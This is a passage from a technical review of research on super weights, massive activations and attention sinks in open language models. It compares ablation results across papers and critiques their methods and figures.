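| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7, 24 | 269 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2, 4 | 525, 1113, 1693 |

In every model except Phi-3-mini, all the super weights write to the same coordinate. Phi-3-mini's six super weights connect each of two intermediate values to the same three coordinates. The important unit in these models may therefore be a very large intermediate value together with the few coordinates that super weights connect it to.

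The coordinates for Llama 2 also match earlier work on activations. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in coordinate 2533 of the 7B model and 4743 of the 13B model, beginning in the same layers as the super weights. Deleting the super weight in Llama-7B lowered the model's massive activation by 75%, direct evidence that the weight produces most of that activation.

Of the 21 listed super weights, 18 are in the first five layers. Yu and colleagues write that super weights always lie in an early layer, but OLMo-7B has one in layer 24 of 32. All 21 are in down-projections, partly because the search covered only those matrices. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) made Llama 3 8B collapse by zeroing five rows in each of two matrices in one layer, the gate-projection and the up-projection. These rows together produce five intermediate values and contain about 41,000 weights. The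 experiment therefore removed far more than a single weight, but it shows that the matrices before the down-projection can also contain indispensable weights.

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions does not seem to move its super weights. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in the chat version of Llama 2 7B as in the base model, and likewise for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B.

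### Changing the weight instead of deleting it

Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3. The best factor raised average accuracy from 70.12% to 70.51% in Llama-7B, and by 0.10 points or less in Llama-13B, Llama-30B and Mistral 7B. They interpret this as a consistent improvement, but they chose the factor that scored highest on the same tests they report. Picking the best of several nearly equal scores usually produces a small gain by chance. The results are stronger evidence that the models tolerate a somewhat larger super weight than that they benefit from one.

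Deleting the super weight shifted Llama-7B's predictions towards very common words and punctuation. Across 500 LAMBADA prompts, the average probability of "the" roughly doubled, while the average for a period rose about fivefold and for a comma about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

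Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords, common words such as "the" that carry little content. But the shift toward stopwords when a super weight is removed may instead be a symptom of general damage. A model that can make little use of the context, for whatever reason, does best by predicting common tokens. LAMBADA also makes this shift more likely, because its missing words usually carry content, so a less certain model will tend to move probability from content words to common ones. A better test would compare removing the super weight with other damage that raises the loss equally.

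### Restoring the activation

If a super weight matters only because it produces a massive activation, restoring that activation should repair the model. Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight in Llama-7B and restored the activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.14% to about 50%, which they describe as recovering 42% of the loss.

Even the 42% figure may be too high, because two of the scores behind it may be copying errors. The reported HellaSwag and Winogrande scores after restoration equal the intact model's to two decimal places, although LAMBADA accuracy recovered only to 12.79%. Without HellaSwag and Winogrande, the recovery over the other five tasks is about 31%. Perplexity on WikiText fell only from 1,211 to 721, which reverses about 10% of the damage measured in average loss, and the figure for C4 is almost the same.

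The activation accounts for part of the super weight's importance, but apparently not most of it. A massive activation occurs at one token, but the weight multiplies intermediate value 7003 at every token, so its smaller contributions at other tokens may also matter.

An informal experiment on OLMo-1B fits this explanation. *Superweight Surgery* reports that deleting one of the model's two listed super weights raised perplexity on a sample of WikiText from 17.4 to 2,884. The damaged model completed "Tokyo is in" with "the ocean" and began to repeat itself. The experimenter then trained a correction to the row of weights that writes to coordinate 1764, leaving everything else unchanged. After 400 training steps on a laptop, the correction had lowered perplexity to 25.2, undoing 93% of the increase in average loss.

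The correction spread over many entries of the row rather than just restoring the missing weight, and keeping only the 16 largest entries made it much less effective. It could affect the model only through coordinate 1764, but it could do so at every token, unlike Yu and colleagues' restored activation. The comparison is loose because the models differ and training may have made the row compensate in ways the original weight never did. Still, the result shows that OLMo-1B can work without that weight if others in the row change to replace it.

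### The replication and the question of size

Subramanian and colleagues deleted super weights in five models and measured perplexity on WikiText and accuracy on ARC-Easy.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
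| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

All five models collapsed, and perplexity rose more than 1,000-fold in four of them. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but it kept most of its accuracy, which Subramanian and colleagues attribute to the test's multiple-choice format.

The paper is inconsistent about how the team chose the OLMo weights. The methods section describes a ranking by size, while the results and the discussion of limitations attribute the choice to Yu and colleagues' coordinates. *Superweight Surgery* helps resolve the doubt for OLMo-1B, because it started from a published coordinate and found the same kind of collapse.

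In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found in the down-projections:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.92 | 8.92 | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.51 | 9.51 | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.96 | 11.96 | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 12.21 | 12.21 | 76.8% | 76.8% |
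| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 24.08 | 24.04 | 85.9% | 85.8% |

These results show that size alone does not make a weight critical. Deleting Qwen2.5's largest weights changed nothing, even though they are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. Yu and colleagues' control with 7,000 weights supports this, since some of those weights were larger than the super weight. A critical weight must have a large input and produce a value that later layers use.

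Subramanian and colleagues go further and conclude that collapse from deleting super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs". Their experiment can't establish this, because they tested only two weights in each of these five models and chose them by size, a criterion their own results showed to be unreliable. The same test might have missed the super weight in Llama-7B, where several other weights are larger. They acknowledge that searching for activation spikes may find critical weights that ranking by size misses.

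There is some reason to expect such a weight in Llama 3.1 8B. Its close relative Llama 3 8B collapsed after losing three such weights, and Oh and colleagues found the Llama models they tested highly sensitive to the loss of a few intermediate values. Gemma 2 may have none, because Oh and colleagues zeroed the entire gate- and up-projections of the layer they targeted in models of that family without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Running the spike search on all five models and deleting whatever it finds would be a much better test than deleting their largest weights.

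## How one weight affects every later layer

Llama 2 7B has one known super weight, which connects intermediate value 7890 of an early feed-forward block to coordinate 2533 of the residual stream. At the first token of a text, this coordinate jumps to about 2,557, while the median value is about 0.2. The large value stays in the stream through most of the network, where it affects how every later token attends to the first one.

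The papers that describe these steps number the layers differently. Yu and colleagues count layers from zero, as do Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. Sun, Chen and colleagues count them from one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, which gives 64 blocks for the model's 32 layers. After conversion, the numbers agree:

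| Event | Yu | Li | Sun, Chen | Sun, Canziani | Place in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large value appears | layer 1 | layer 1 | layer 2 | block 4 | second layer, feed-forward block |
| Attention concentrates on the first token | | layer 2 | layer 3 | | third layer |
| Large value disappears | | | after layer 30 | block 62 | 31st layer, feed-forward block |

### Why the first token is different

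A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier ones, so softmax gives it an attention probability of 1, and every head returns that token's own value vector. For the first token, an attention block therefore multiplies its input by the same matrix in every text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this fixed matrix turns the first token's vector towards one direction, almost regardless of which token it is. They put each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 31,887 of them developed massive activations. Most of the rest were rare characters whose embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the network) had hardly moved from their random starting values. The tokens that developed massive activations at the start of a text rarely did so at later positions.

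Li and colleagues emphasize averaging instead. A later token receives a weighted average of many value vectors, which varies less than the vectors themselves. For example, the plain average of ten unrelated values, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of 0.1. They ran Llama 2 7B on texts of random tokens and found that the attention output varied much more from text to text at the first position than at later ones.

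Two interventions made an ordinary token behave like a first token. Blocking the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token made later tokens give it a large share of their attention. Amplifying the difference between its attention output and the average output had the same effect. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not, so size alone was not enough. The first position seems to matter mainly because a token there can attend only to itself.

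High variance can't be the whole explanation, because variance is measured across a collection of texts and the feed-forward block receives one vector at a time. The fixed matrix that Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe would also explain why nearly all first tokens trigger the same response.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the massive activations at the first period or line break to early attention heads where these tokens attend mostly to themselves, nearly like a first token, which can attend only to itself. Long repetitions can have a similar effect because the average of identical vectors is as large as each vector.

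### One neuron with a squared response

A neuron in a feed-forward block consists of the weights tied to one intermediate value: a column in the gate-projection, a column in the up-projection, and a row in the down-projection. Li and colleagues call neuron 7890 a super neuron because its gate and up columns are exceptionally large. The first token's vector matches the gate column well and gives a very large product with the up column. For the later tokens they examined, the vector either matched the gate column poorly or its product with the up column was negligible.

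Most entries in the neuron's down-projection row are close to zero, but a few are large, including the super weight, which writes to coordinate 2533. Yu and colleagues write its position as [2533, 7890], with the output coordinate first, while Li and colleagues put the neuron first.

The gated design makes this neuron extremely selective. Call its gate column g, its up column u and its input x. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so for the first token the intermediate value is roughly (g·x)(u·x). Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that g and u are nearly parallel in neurons that produce spikes. If s is a vector of length 1 in their shared direction, both factors are proportional to s·x, and the output at coordinate 2533 is approximately

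λ(s·x)²

where λ combines the sizes of g and u with the super weight. Doubling the match between x and s quadruples the output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call this a directional quadratic amplifier. They added up the contributions of all neurons to each output coordinate, and for the coordinates with spikes, a single direction accounted for nearly the whole response.

RMSNorm has already set the length of x to √4,096 = 64, apart from its learned constants, so the output depends only on the angle θ between x and s:

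λ(s·x)² = 4,096 λ cos²θ

A random direction in a space this large typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with s, which gives an output of about λ. A moderately good match, with a cosine of 0.5, gives 1,024λ in one step. A vector that points the opposite way has little effect, because its gate value is negative and Swish maps that value to nearly zero.

The spike at coordinate 2533 comes with a second one of about −1,507 at coordinate 1415. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the coordinates with spikes respond to nearly the same direction s, so their spikes appear together and in a nearly fixed ratio. In earlier measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues across 100 texts, the two values had standard deviations of 141 and 83. Each value's standard deviation was about 5.5% of its mean, as one would expect if both values depended on the same squared term.

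After the second layer, the spikes stay in the residual stream. Later blocks add values to the same coordinates, but these are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spikes. The feed-forward block in the 31st layer then cancels the spikes by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the spikes appear later, in the seventh of 36 layers, and the last two layers cancel them.

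The cancellation makes sense because the model also has to use the first token's vector to predict the second token. If the spikes were still there at the end, the final normalization would make everything else in that vector tiny.

### What normalization does to the spikes

Take a vector of 4,096 coordinates with 2,557 in one, −1,507 in another, and values of about 0.5 in size in the rest. Its root-mean-square size is

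r = √((2,557² + 1,507² + 4,094 × 0.5²) / 4,096) ≈ 46

RMSNorm divides every coordinate by r:

| | Size r | Coordinate 2533 | Coordinate 1415 | Other coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both spikes | 46 | 55 | −32 | about 0.01 |
| With both set to zero | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | about 1 |

The two spikes account for 99.99% of the vector's squared length, so the next block receives the other 4,094 coordinates at about 1/90 of the size they would have without the spikes. The information in those coordinates is still in the residual stream, but later blocks receive almost none of it from this token until the spikes disappear.

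Li and colleagues measured the same effect in the model itself, at the start of the third layer. After normalization, coordinate 2533 had a size of 1.26, about 260 times the average of 0.0048 for the other coordinates. This is much lower than the 55 in the example, presumably because RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, and the constant for coordinate 2533 is small.

An attention head computes a token's key as a weighted sum of its normalized coordinates. For the first token, nearly the whole sum comes from two coordinates whose values hardly change. If a and b are the key weights that multiply them, with the learned constants included, the key is approximately

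k ≈ 55a − 32b

The weights a and b are the same for every text, so the key is nearly the same whether the first word is "Summer" or "The". Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of different tokens with spikes varied in direction before the second layer's feed-forward block but pointed in almost the same direction after it, with cosine similarities close to 1.

### From a constant key to an attention sink

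Because the first token's key is constant, any head can learn queries that usually match it better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens. When this happens, the first token receives most of that head's attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink because it attracts attention despite having little relevant meaning.

Attention sinks are very common. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest share of attention in 98% of heads.

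In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative after the spikes appeared, while scores for the tokens with spikes were slightly positive. Because softmax uses exponentials, a modest difference in scores can produce a large difference in attention. If a token with a spike scores 1 and a hundred other tokens each score −5, the token with the spike receives about 80% of the attention.

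According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token, which carries the massive activation, has a much larger hidden state than other tokens but much smaller keys and values. Its high attention score comes from the small angle between its key and the queries. Because its value vector is small, a head that gives it most of its attention adds little to the residual stream.

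A feed-forward block handles each token separately, so the large value stored at the first token can reach other tokens only through attention. From the third layer on, every later token compares its queries with the first token's key in every head, which is how the value affects the rest of the network.

### Zero against the average

If later layers only need the massive activations to be large and constant, replacing them with a typical value should do no harm. The full results of Sun, Chen and colleagues' test on Llama 2 7B, with averages taken over 100 texts, confirm this:

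| Measure | Intact | Four values set to zero | Four values set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| Perplexity on C4 | 7.85 | infinite | 7.86 |
| Perplexity on PG-19 | 8.57 | infinite | 8.59 |
| Average accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |

The collapse must come from losing the constant, which carries no information about any particular text because it is the same for every text. The test provides no evidence that these four values store facts or other information about a text's content.

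RMSNorm may explain why the variation is unimportant even though its standard deviation, 141, is about 700 times the median value. If both spikes grow by 5%, r also grows by about 5%, and the normalized spikes stay at 55 and −32. Later blocks would therefore barely receive the variation, even in the intact model.

Setting the spikes to zero makes the first token's other coordinates about 90 times larger when they reach the next attention block, so its key and value vectors change completely. Heads that normally give most of their attention to a constant key then distribute it differently. The later layers were trained with that constant in place, and their weights don't adjust when it is removed.

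### What the constant might be for

The test shows that Llama 2 7B needs the constant, but not what the constant does. Sun, Chen and colleagues propose that it acts as a bias, a fixed term that a layer adds regardless of its input. They split the attention output for "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." into the contribution from the tokens with spikes ("Summer" and the first period) and the contribution from all other tokens. The contribution from the tokens with spikes was almost identical at every token and similar across texts, as expected of a bias.

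They also suggest why the model would store the bias at these tokens. The first token is the only one that every other token can attend to, and a period has so little meaning that overwriting it loses little information. The first layers may need to copy useful information from these tokens to others before the spikes appear. These guesses are plausible, but the experiments do not test them directly. There is better evidence that massive activations act as attention biases, because a GPT-2 model that they trained with explicit attention biases did not develop massive activations.

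Another common explanation is that sinks give heads somewhere to put unused attention, since each head's attention shares must add up to one. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the beginning marker has the smallest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and close to zero otherwise.

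OpenAI's gpt-oss also supports this explanation. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) notes that each attention head in gpt-oss has a learned extra score that can absorb attention, so no real token has to. The bias and unused-attention accounts are compatible, because a head attending to the sink does almost nothing when the sink's value vector is close to zero and adds a constant when the vector is larger.

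This also fits the different effects of removing heads and removing the token they attend to. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that many heads dominated by a sink contribute little, although removing the beginning marker can badly damage a model trained to rely on it. Barbero and colleagues measured this damage in a small model with 120 million weights, which they trained with the marker always in first place. Without the marker, the average loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero.

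When Barbero and colleagues trained a model without a fixed marker, 65% of heads still formed a sink at whatever token came first.

### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks, besides absorbing attention, help prevent what they call over-mixing. Attention repeatedly averages information from different tokens, and in a deep network processing long texts, too much averaging could make the tokens' vectors nearly indistinguishable.

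To illustrate the risk, suppose each layer halves the difference between two tokens' vectors. After ten layers, less than 0.1% of the difference remains. If sinks absorb most of the attention and each layer removes only a tenth of the difference, 35% remains. Real transformers are more complicated because the residual stream keeps each token's earlier vector and the feed-forward blocks can separate tokens again.

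Their mathematical argument puts an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. They derive this limit by multiplying the attention shares along every route through the layers from one token to the other. Attention to a sink lowers the shares on the other routes, which lowers the limit. A lower limit makes strong mixing less likely, but it doesn't show that training creates sinks for this reason.

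The experiments provide three kinds of support:

- In Gemma 7B, replacing a word such as "greatest" with "best" changed the other tokens' vectors much more when the beginning marker was missing.
- Small models trained on passages of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer passages formed many. All of them trained on 5 billion tokens in total and reached similar losses.
- In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink rose from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

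The Gemma result is the most direct evidence, but removing the marker also gives the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on, so some of the extra sensitivity may come from general damage. The passage-length experiment is cleaner because Barbero and colleagues controlled the training. They found that longer texts lead to more sinks, as they had predicted. But longer texts also contain more irrelevant tokens for heads to avoid, so the unused-attention account could predict the same result.

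Sun, Canziani and colleagues give a related explanation, in which sinks help some heads focus on nearby tokens. But they also report that training can suppress either massive activations or sinks without making language prediction worse. A trained model may therefore depend on a function that a differently designed model can perform in another way.

### Robustness to small changes

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026), Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues argue that massive activations protect a network against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to the input chosen to alter the output.

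Their argument begins with a simple kind of neuron that outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. The neuron's behavior changes abruptly where the sum crosses zero. For an input x, weights w and a bias b, the distance to this boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose a neuron has weights 0.1 and 1, inputs 1,000 and 2, and a bias b of zero. The weighted sum is 102, and the distance to the neuron's boundary is about 101. If the 1,000 becomes zero, the distance falls to about 2, so a much smaller change to the input can push the neuron across the boundary. A large activation can keep many neurons away from their boundaries at once if their weights on it are large enough.

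Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the largest activations in three models and, as a control, the same number of random ones. They counted how many predictions stayed the same under attack, correct or not. The table shows results for the two language models, a small GPT trained on Shakespeare with four activations zeroed and Pythia 160M with six.

| Model | Activations removed | Accuracy | Unchanged under attack |
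|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT | largest | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT | random | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 160M | largest | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| Pythia 160M | random | 40.6% | 6.1% |

Removing the largest activations also brought more neuron boundaries close to the data, as the theory predicts. In the larger Pythia 1.4B, massive activations and resistance to attack increased at about the same time during training. These results are good evidence that the two are connected in these models. However, the zeroing test doesn't fully separate a loss of robustness from general damage, because a model that has lost half its accuracy may have less stable predictions for many reasons.

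Applying the explanation to Llama 2 raises a more serious difficulty. Pythia has massive activations at every token, so they could protect the calculation behind each prediction. Llama 2 7B has them at only one or two tokens, so no massive activation keeps neurons away from their boundaries at the other tokens. Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave the robustness of such models for future work. Their theory also omits attention and normalization, the two operations that connect Llama 2's massive activations to the other tokens.

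### Do super weights act through sinks?

The steps in Llama 2 7B suggest that the model collapses because deleting the super weight removes the massive activation, which removes the attention sink, which ruins the predictions. Several experiments support parts of this chain. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B prevented the massive activations from forming and kept the share of heads with a sink at zero in every layer.

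*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the experts (parallel feed-forward blocks) that produced the outliers eliminated the sink at the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also treats sinks as a consequence of massive activations, rather than of softmax, because the sinks consistently appeared in the layers after those activations. It found that moderately weakening the sinks improved performance, while eliminating them made it worse.

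But Yu and colleagues tested the chain by deleting the super weights, expecting the attention sinks to disappear. The sinks remained, even though the quality of the model's output collapsed.

The experiments removed different amounts of the massive activations, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Deleting Llama-7B's super weight reduced its massive activation by 75%. In the RMSNorm example, cutting both spikes by 75% lowers r from 46 to 11.6, but the normalized spikes are still about 55 and −32. The key would hardly change, so the sink should remain. Both spikes would have to shrink by about 99% before the other coordinates became important again.

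The calculation is only a rough guide to Llama-7B, because deleting one weight might shrink one spike much more than another and so change the key's direction. Still, the calculation explains how the sink could survive the loss of a super weight but not the removal of a feed-forward block's whole contribution.

Models can also have sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues produced such models by changing the normalization, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another training change with the same result. Massive activations are therefore only one way to create a sink, but a model trained with them can still depend on them.

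If the sinks survive, something else must cause much of the collapse in Llama-7B. Yu and colleagues estimate that restoring the massive activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight's contributions at other tokens may matter too.

These contributions could have an effect even if they are small compared with the spike. If the neuron in Llama 2 7B were a thousandth as active at an ordinary token as at the first one, the super weight would add about 2.6 to coordinate 2533, more than ten times the median value of 0.2. This would affect the token without passing through the sink.

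Llama-7B may have a second massive activation at a period or line break, as Llama 2 7B does, and restoring only the one at the first token would leave the second missing. To test whether the super weight's smaller contributions at ordinary tokens also matter, researchers could keep its product at the tokens with massive activations and set it to zero everywhere else. If the model still collapsed, those smaller contributions would be essential too.

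## Which models collapse, and parts that fail only together

Setting the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero makes the model collapse, while setting them to their averages does no harm. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues ran both tests on 17 models with massive activations, and only six collapsed.

They computed the averages from 100 samples of training text, separately for the first token and for later ones. The table shows WikiText perplexity for 15 of the models, with the beginning-of-text marker in place.

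| Model | Gated feed-forward blocks | Intact | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | yes | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral 7B | yes | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B | yes | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | yes | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama 2 7B | yes | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma 3 4B | yes | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Falcon 7B | no | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | 8.05 | 101.73 |
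| Gemma 3 1B | yes | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | yes | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | yes | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | yes | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Falcon 2 11B | no | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| OPT-6.7B | no | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The other two, GPT-2 and Phi-2, barely changed. Setting the values to their averages kept perplexity within about 0.02 of the original in every model, so the models that collapse seem to need a constant value, as Llama 2 does.

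All six models that collapsed have gated feed-forward blocks, but so do Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B, which were almost unharmed. Size doesn't predict the harm either. In the Gemma 3 family, perplexity rose 25-fold in the 4B model and hardly at all in the 1B and 12B models.

Owen and colleagues found only a weak pattern distinguishing massive activations that a model needs from those that can be zeroed with little harm. Zeroing tends to do more harm if the values rise sharply in the first few layers, stay nearly constant through the middle and fall sharply at the end, as in Llama 2 7B. Falcon 7B, whose values change in slightly more gradual steps, suffered moderate harm. In Falcon 2 11B, the values climb in several steps through the middle layers, and zeroing them had little effect. Gemma 7B is an exception, because it collapsed even though its largest activation jumps in the last layer instead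 of falling.

The pattern may partly come from the test. Owen and colleagues zeroed the values only once, in the layer where they first appear. In Llama 2 7B, one block writes nearly the whole value, so no later block restores it. A model that builds the value in several steps might restore much of it. Zeroing the same coordinates after every layer would show whether Falcon 2 11B works without the values.

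The Gemma models also depend on the beginning marker for more than its massive activations. Without the marker, Gemma 2 9B has no massive activations and a perplexity of 122.6, compared with 7.09 when the marker is present and only the massive activations are set to zero.

### Small groups of critical neurons

A model can also depend on several parts jointly. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest group of neurons whose joint removal causes collapse, in 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Their "neuron" is one entry in a layer's activations, and masking it means setting that entry to zero. The search has two stages:

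1. Add random noise to the embeddings of a short passage, 100 times over, and rank all neurons by how much their activations change on average.
2. Mask the highest-ranked neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity on the passage has risen tenfold.

The groups had between 3 and 45 neurons, most of them in down-projections near the beginning or end of the network. A neuron in a down-projection probably means one of its outputs. If so, masking it is equivalent to deleting a whole row of weights, which is 8,192 weights in Llama 3.2 1B. Masking even three neurons would therefore remove far more weights than removing a single super weight.

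Masking three neurons raised Gemma 7B's perplexity from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹, and Qwen2.5 72B's from 10.23 to about 22,400. (The increase of 20 orders of magnitude reported in the abstract is Gemma 7B's, although the same sentence mentions the 72B model.) Qwen2.5 32B was the most robust. Reaching the threshold of a tenfold increase in perplexity took 45 masked neurons, and perplexity on WikiText was then only 101. When Qin and colleagues raised the threshold to a hundredfold increase, masking 1,000 neurons was not enough to reach it.

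The published shares of critical neurons are harder to interpret. In Llama 3.2 1B, four neurons supposedly make up about six in every hundred million, which implies a total of 62 million neurons. The model's feed-forward blocks have only about 131,000 intermediate values, so the total must include something else, perhaps the same unit counted at several tokens.

The groups are stable across passages and after further training. For passages of at least ten tokens, the search found groups of the same size, and in a 70B model it found the same three neurons for 16 passages in five languages. Masking the same seven positions broke Llama 3 70B and its further-trained versions, Llama 3.1 70B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B.

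After masking, three models with 70 to 72 billion weights scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Qin and colleagues contrast this "complete loss of language capability" with the removal of super weights, which only reduced accuracy. Differences in scoring could explain much of the contrast. Qin's tests required a written answer, often in a fixed format, and gibberish counted as wrong. In Yu and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, Llama-7B could still score points by ranking the options, even though it could no longer write.

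### Random and chosen neurons

As a control, Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 random neurons in the same three large models. Perplexity, averaged over ten draws, rose gradually. Masking the neurons with the largest activations did more harm, and masking those with the largest gradients did some harm that soon leveled off. Neither did nearly as much damage as masking the three to seven neurons that the noise-based search had found.

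An average over random draws can hide large differences between them. In Llama 3.2 1B, masking 10, 100 and 1,000 random outputs of the up-projections gave average perplexities of 17.92, 18.31 and 112.8 over 100 draws. The standard deviation for 1,000 outputs was 191, larger than the average itself, so a few very bad draws must account for much of the increase. The damage was consistently mild in Qwen2.5 0.5B, where perplexity rose from 18.16 to 20.52 with a standard deviation of 0.35.

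### Four neurons in Llama 3.2 1B

For two small models, Qin and colleagues masked every possible subset of the critical neurons. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B has four:

| Neurons masked | Lowest perplexity | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 17.92 |
| Any one | 18.12 | 18.48 |
| Any two | 18.98 | 19.68 |
| Any three | 22.69 | 24.85 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 1,585,571 |

The harm from masking a neuron depends almost entirely on which others are already masked. The least harmful of the four neurons adds 0.011 to the average loss if it is masked first and 11.1, about a thousand times as much, if it is masked last.

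Llama 3.2 3B behaves similarly, though its four neurons differ more in importance. Its perplexity is 13.47 with no neurons masked, at most 14.19 with two masked, between 15.39 and 30.22 with three masked, depending on which three, and about 387,000 with all four masked.

The cross terms that Le Cun and colleagues left out can't account for a jump this large. If the loss were quadratic, the increase from removing all four neurons would equal the sum of the six pair increases minus twice the sum of the four single-neuron increases. For Llama 3.2 1B, this predicts an increase of 0.27 in average loss, or a perplexity of about 23. The loss actually increased by 11.4. A pruning method that correctly measured the effect of removing each weight and each pair would still miss this kind of dependence.

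DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a larger model with three critical neurons, shows the same drop in a single answer. When asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one of the neurons masked, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three. Masking the second neuron already did measurable harm, but "Paris" remained the most likely answer until the third was masked too.

### How backups make a damage curve flat and then vertical

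Parts that can substitute for one another can easily produce a curve like this. If a room has four lamps and any one of them is bright enough to read by, turning off three makes the room dimmer, but you can still read until the fourth goes out.

RMSNorm could produce the same effect in a language model. Suppose the first token's vector has 2,048 coordinates, four of them at 300 and the rest at about 0.5. These sizes are invented, but the calculation is the one that normalization performs:

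| Large values left | Root-mean-square size | Ordinary coordinates after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.3 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Removing three of the large values only doubles the ordinary coordinates. Removing the last one makes them another 13 times larger, and the next block receives an input unlike anything it had in training. The first three removals also have an effect, because each changes the direction of the token's key, but a head may still work if the key points roughly the right way.

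Backups also protect a model against random damage. Damaging a random half of the units hits a particular unit half the time, but hits all four units in a group that back each other up only one time in 16. If the damage hits a random tenth of the units, the chances are one in ten and one in 10,000.

Another of Qin and colleagues' experiments partly supports the normalization account. They multiplied the seven critical neurons of Llama 3.3 70B by a constant instead of masking them:

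| Multiplied by | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.81 |

Reversing the signs did far less harm than setting the values to zero. This makes sense if much of the neurons' effect is to keep other coordinates small, since normalization depends on a value's size, not its sign. But this explanation fits less well with the model's collapse when the values were scaled by 0.3, since they should still have dominated the vector at that size. Later layers may need the values to exceed some minimum before adding to them, or the neurons may have other effects.

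Qin and colleagues reject normalization as the cause. They report that masking changed the RMSNorm values by exactly zero on average over all layers. This can hardly be true of RMSNorm's outputs, since the model's predictions changed completely. Perhaps they compared the learned constants, which masking cannot affect. They also removed the normalization at one position at a time, and the masked model stayed broken. That test is weak too, because it leaves the normalization in all the other layers and damages the model in a new way.

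### Why deleting a large weight can do nothing

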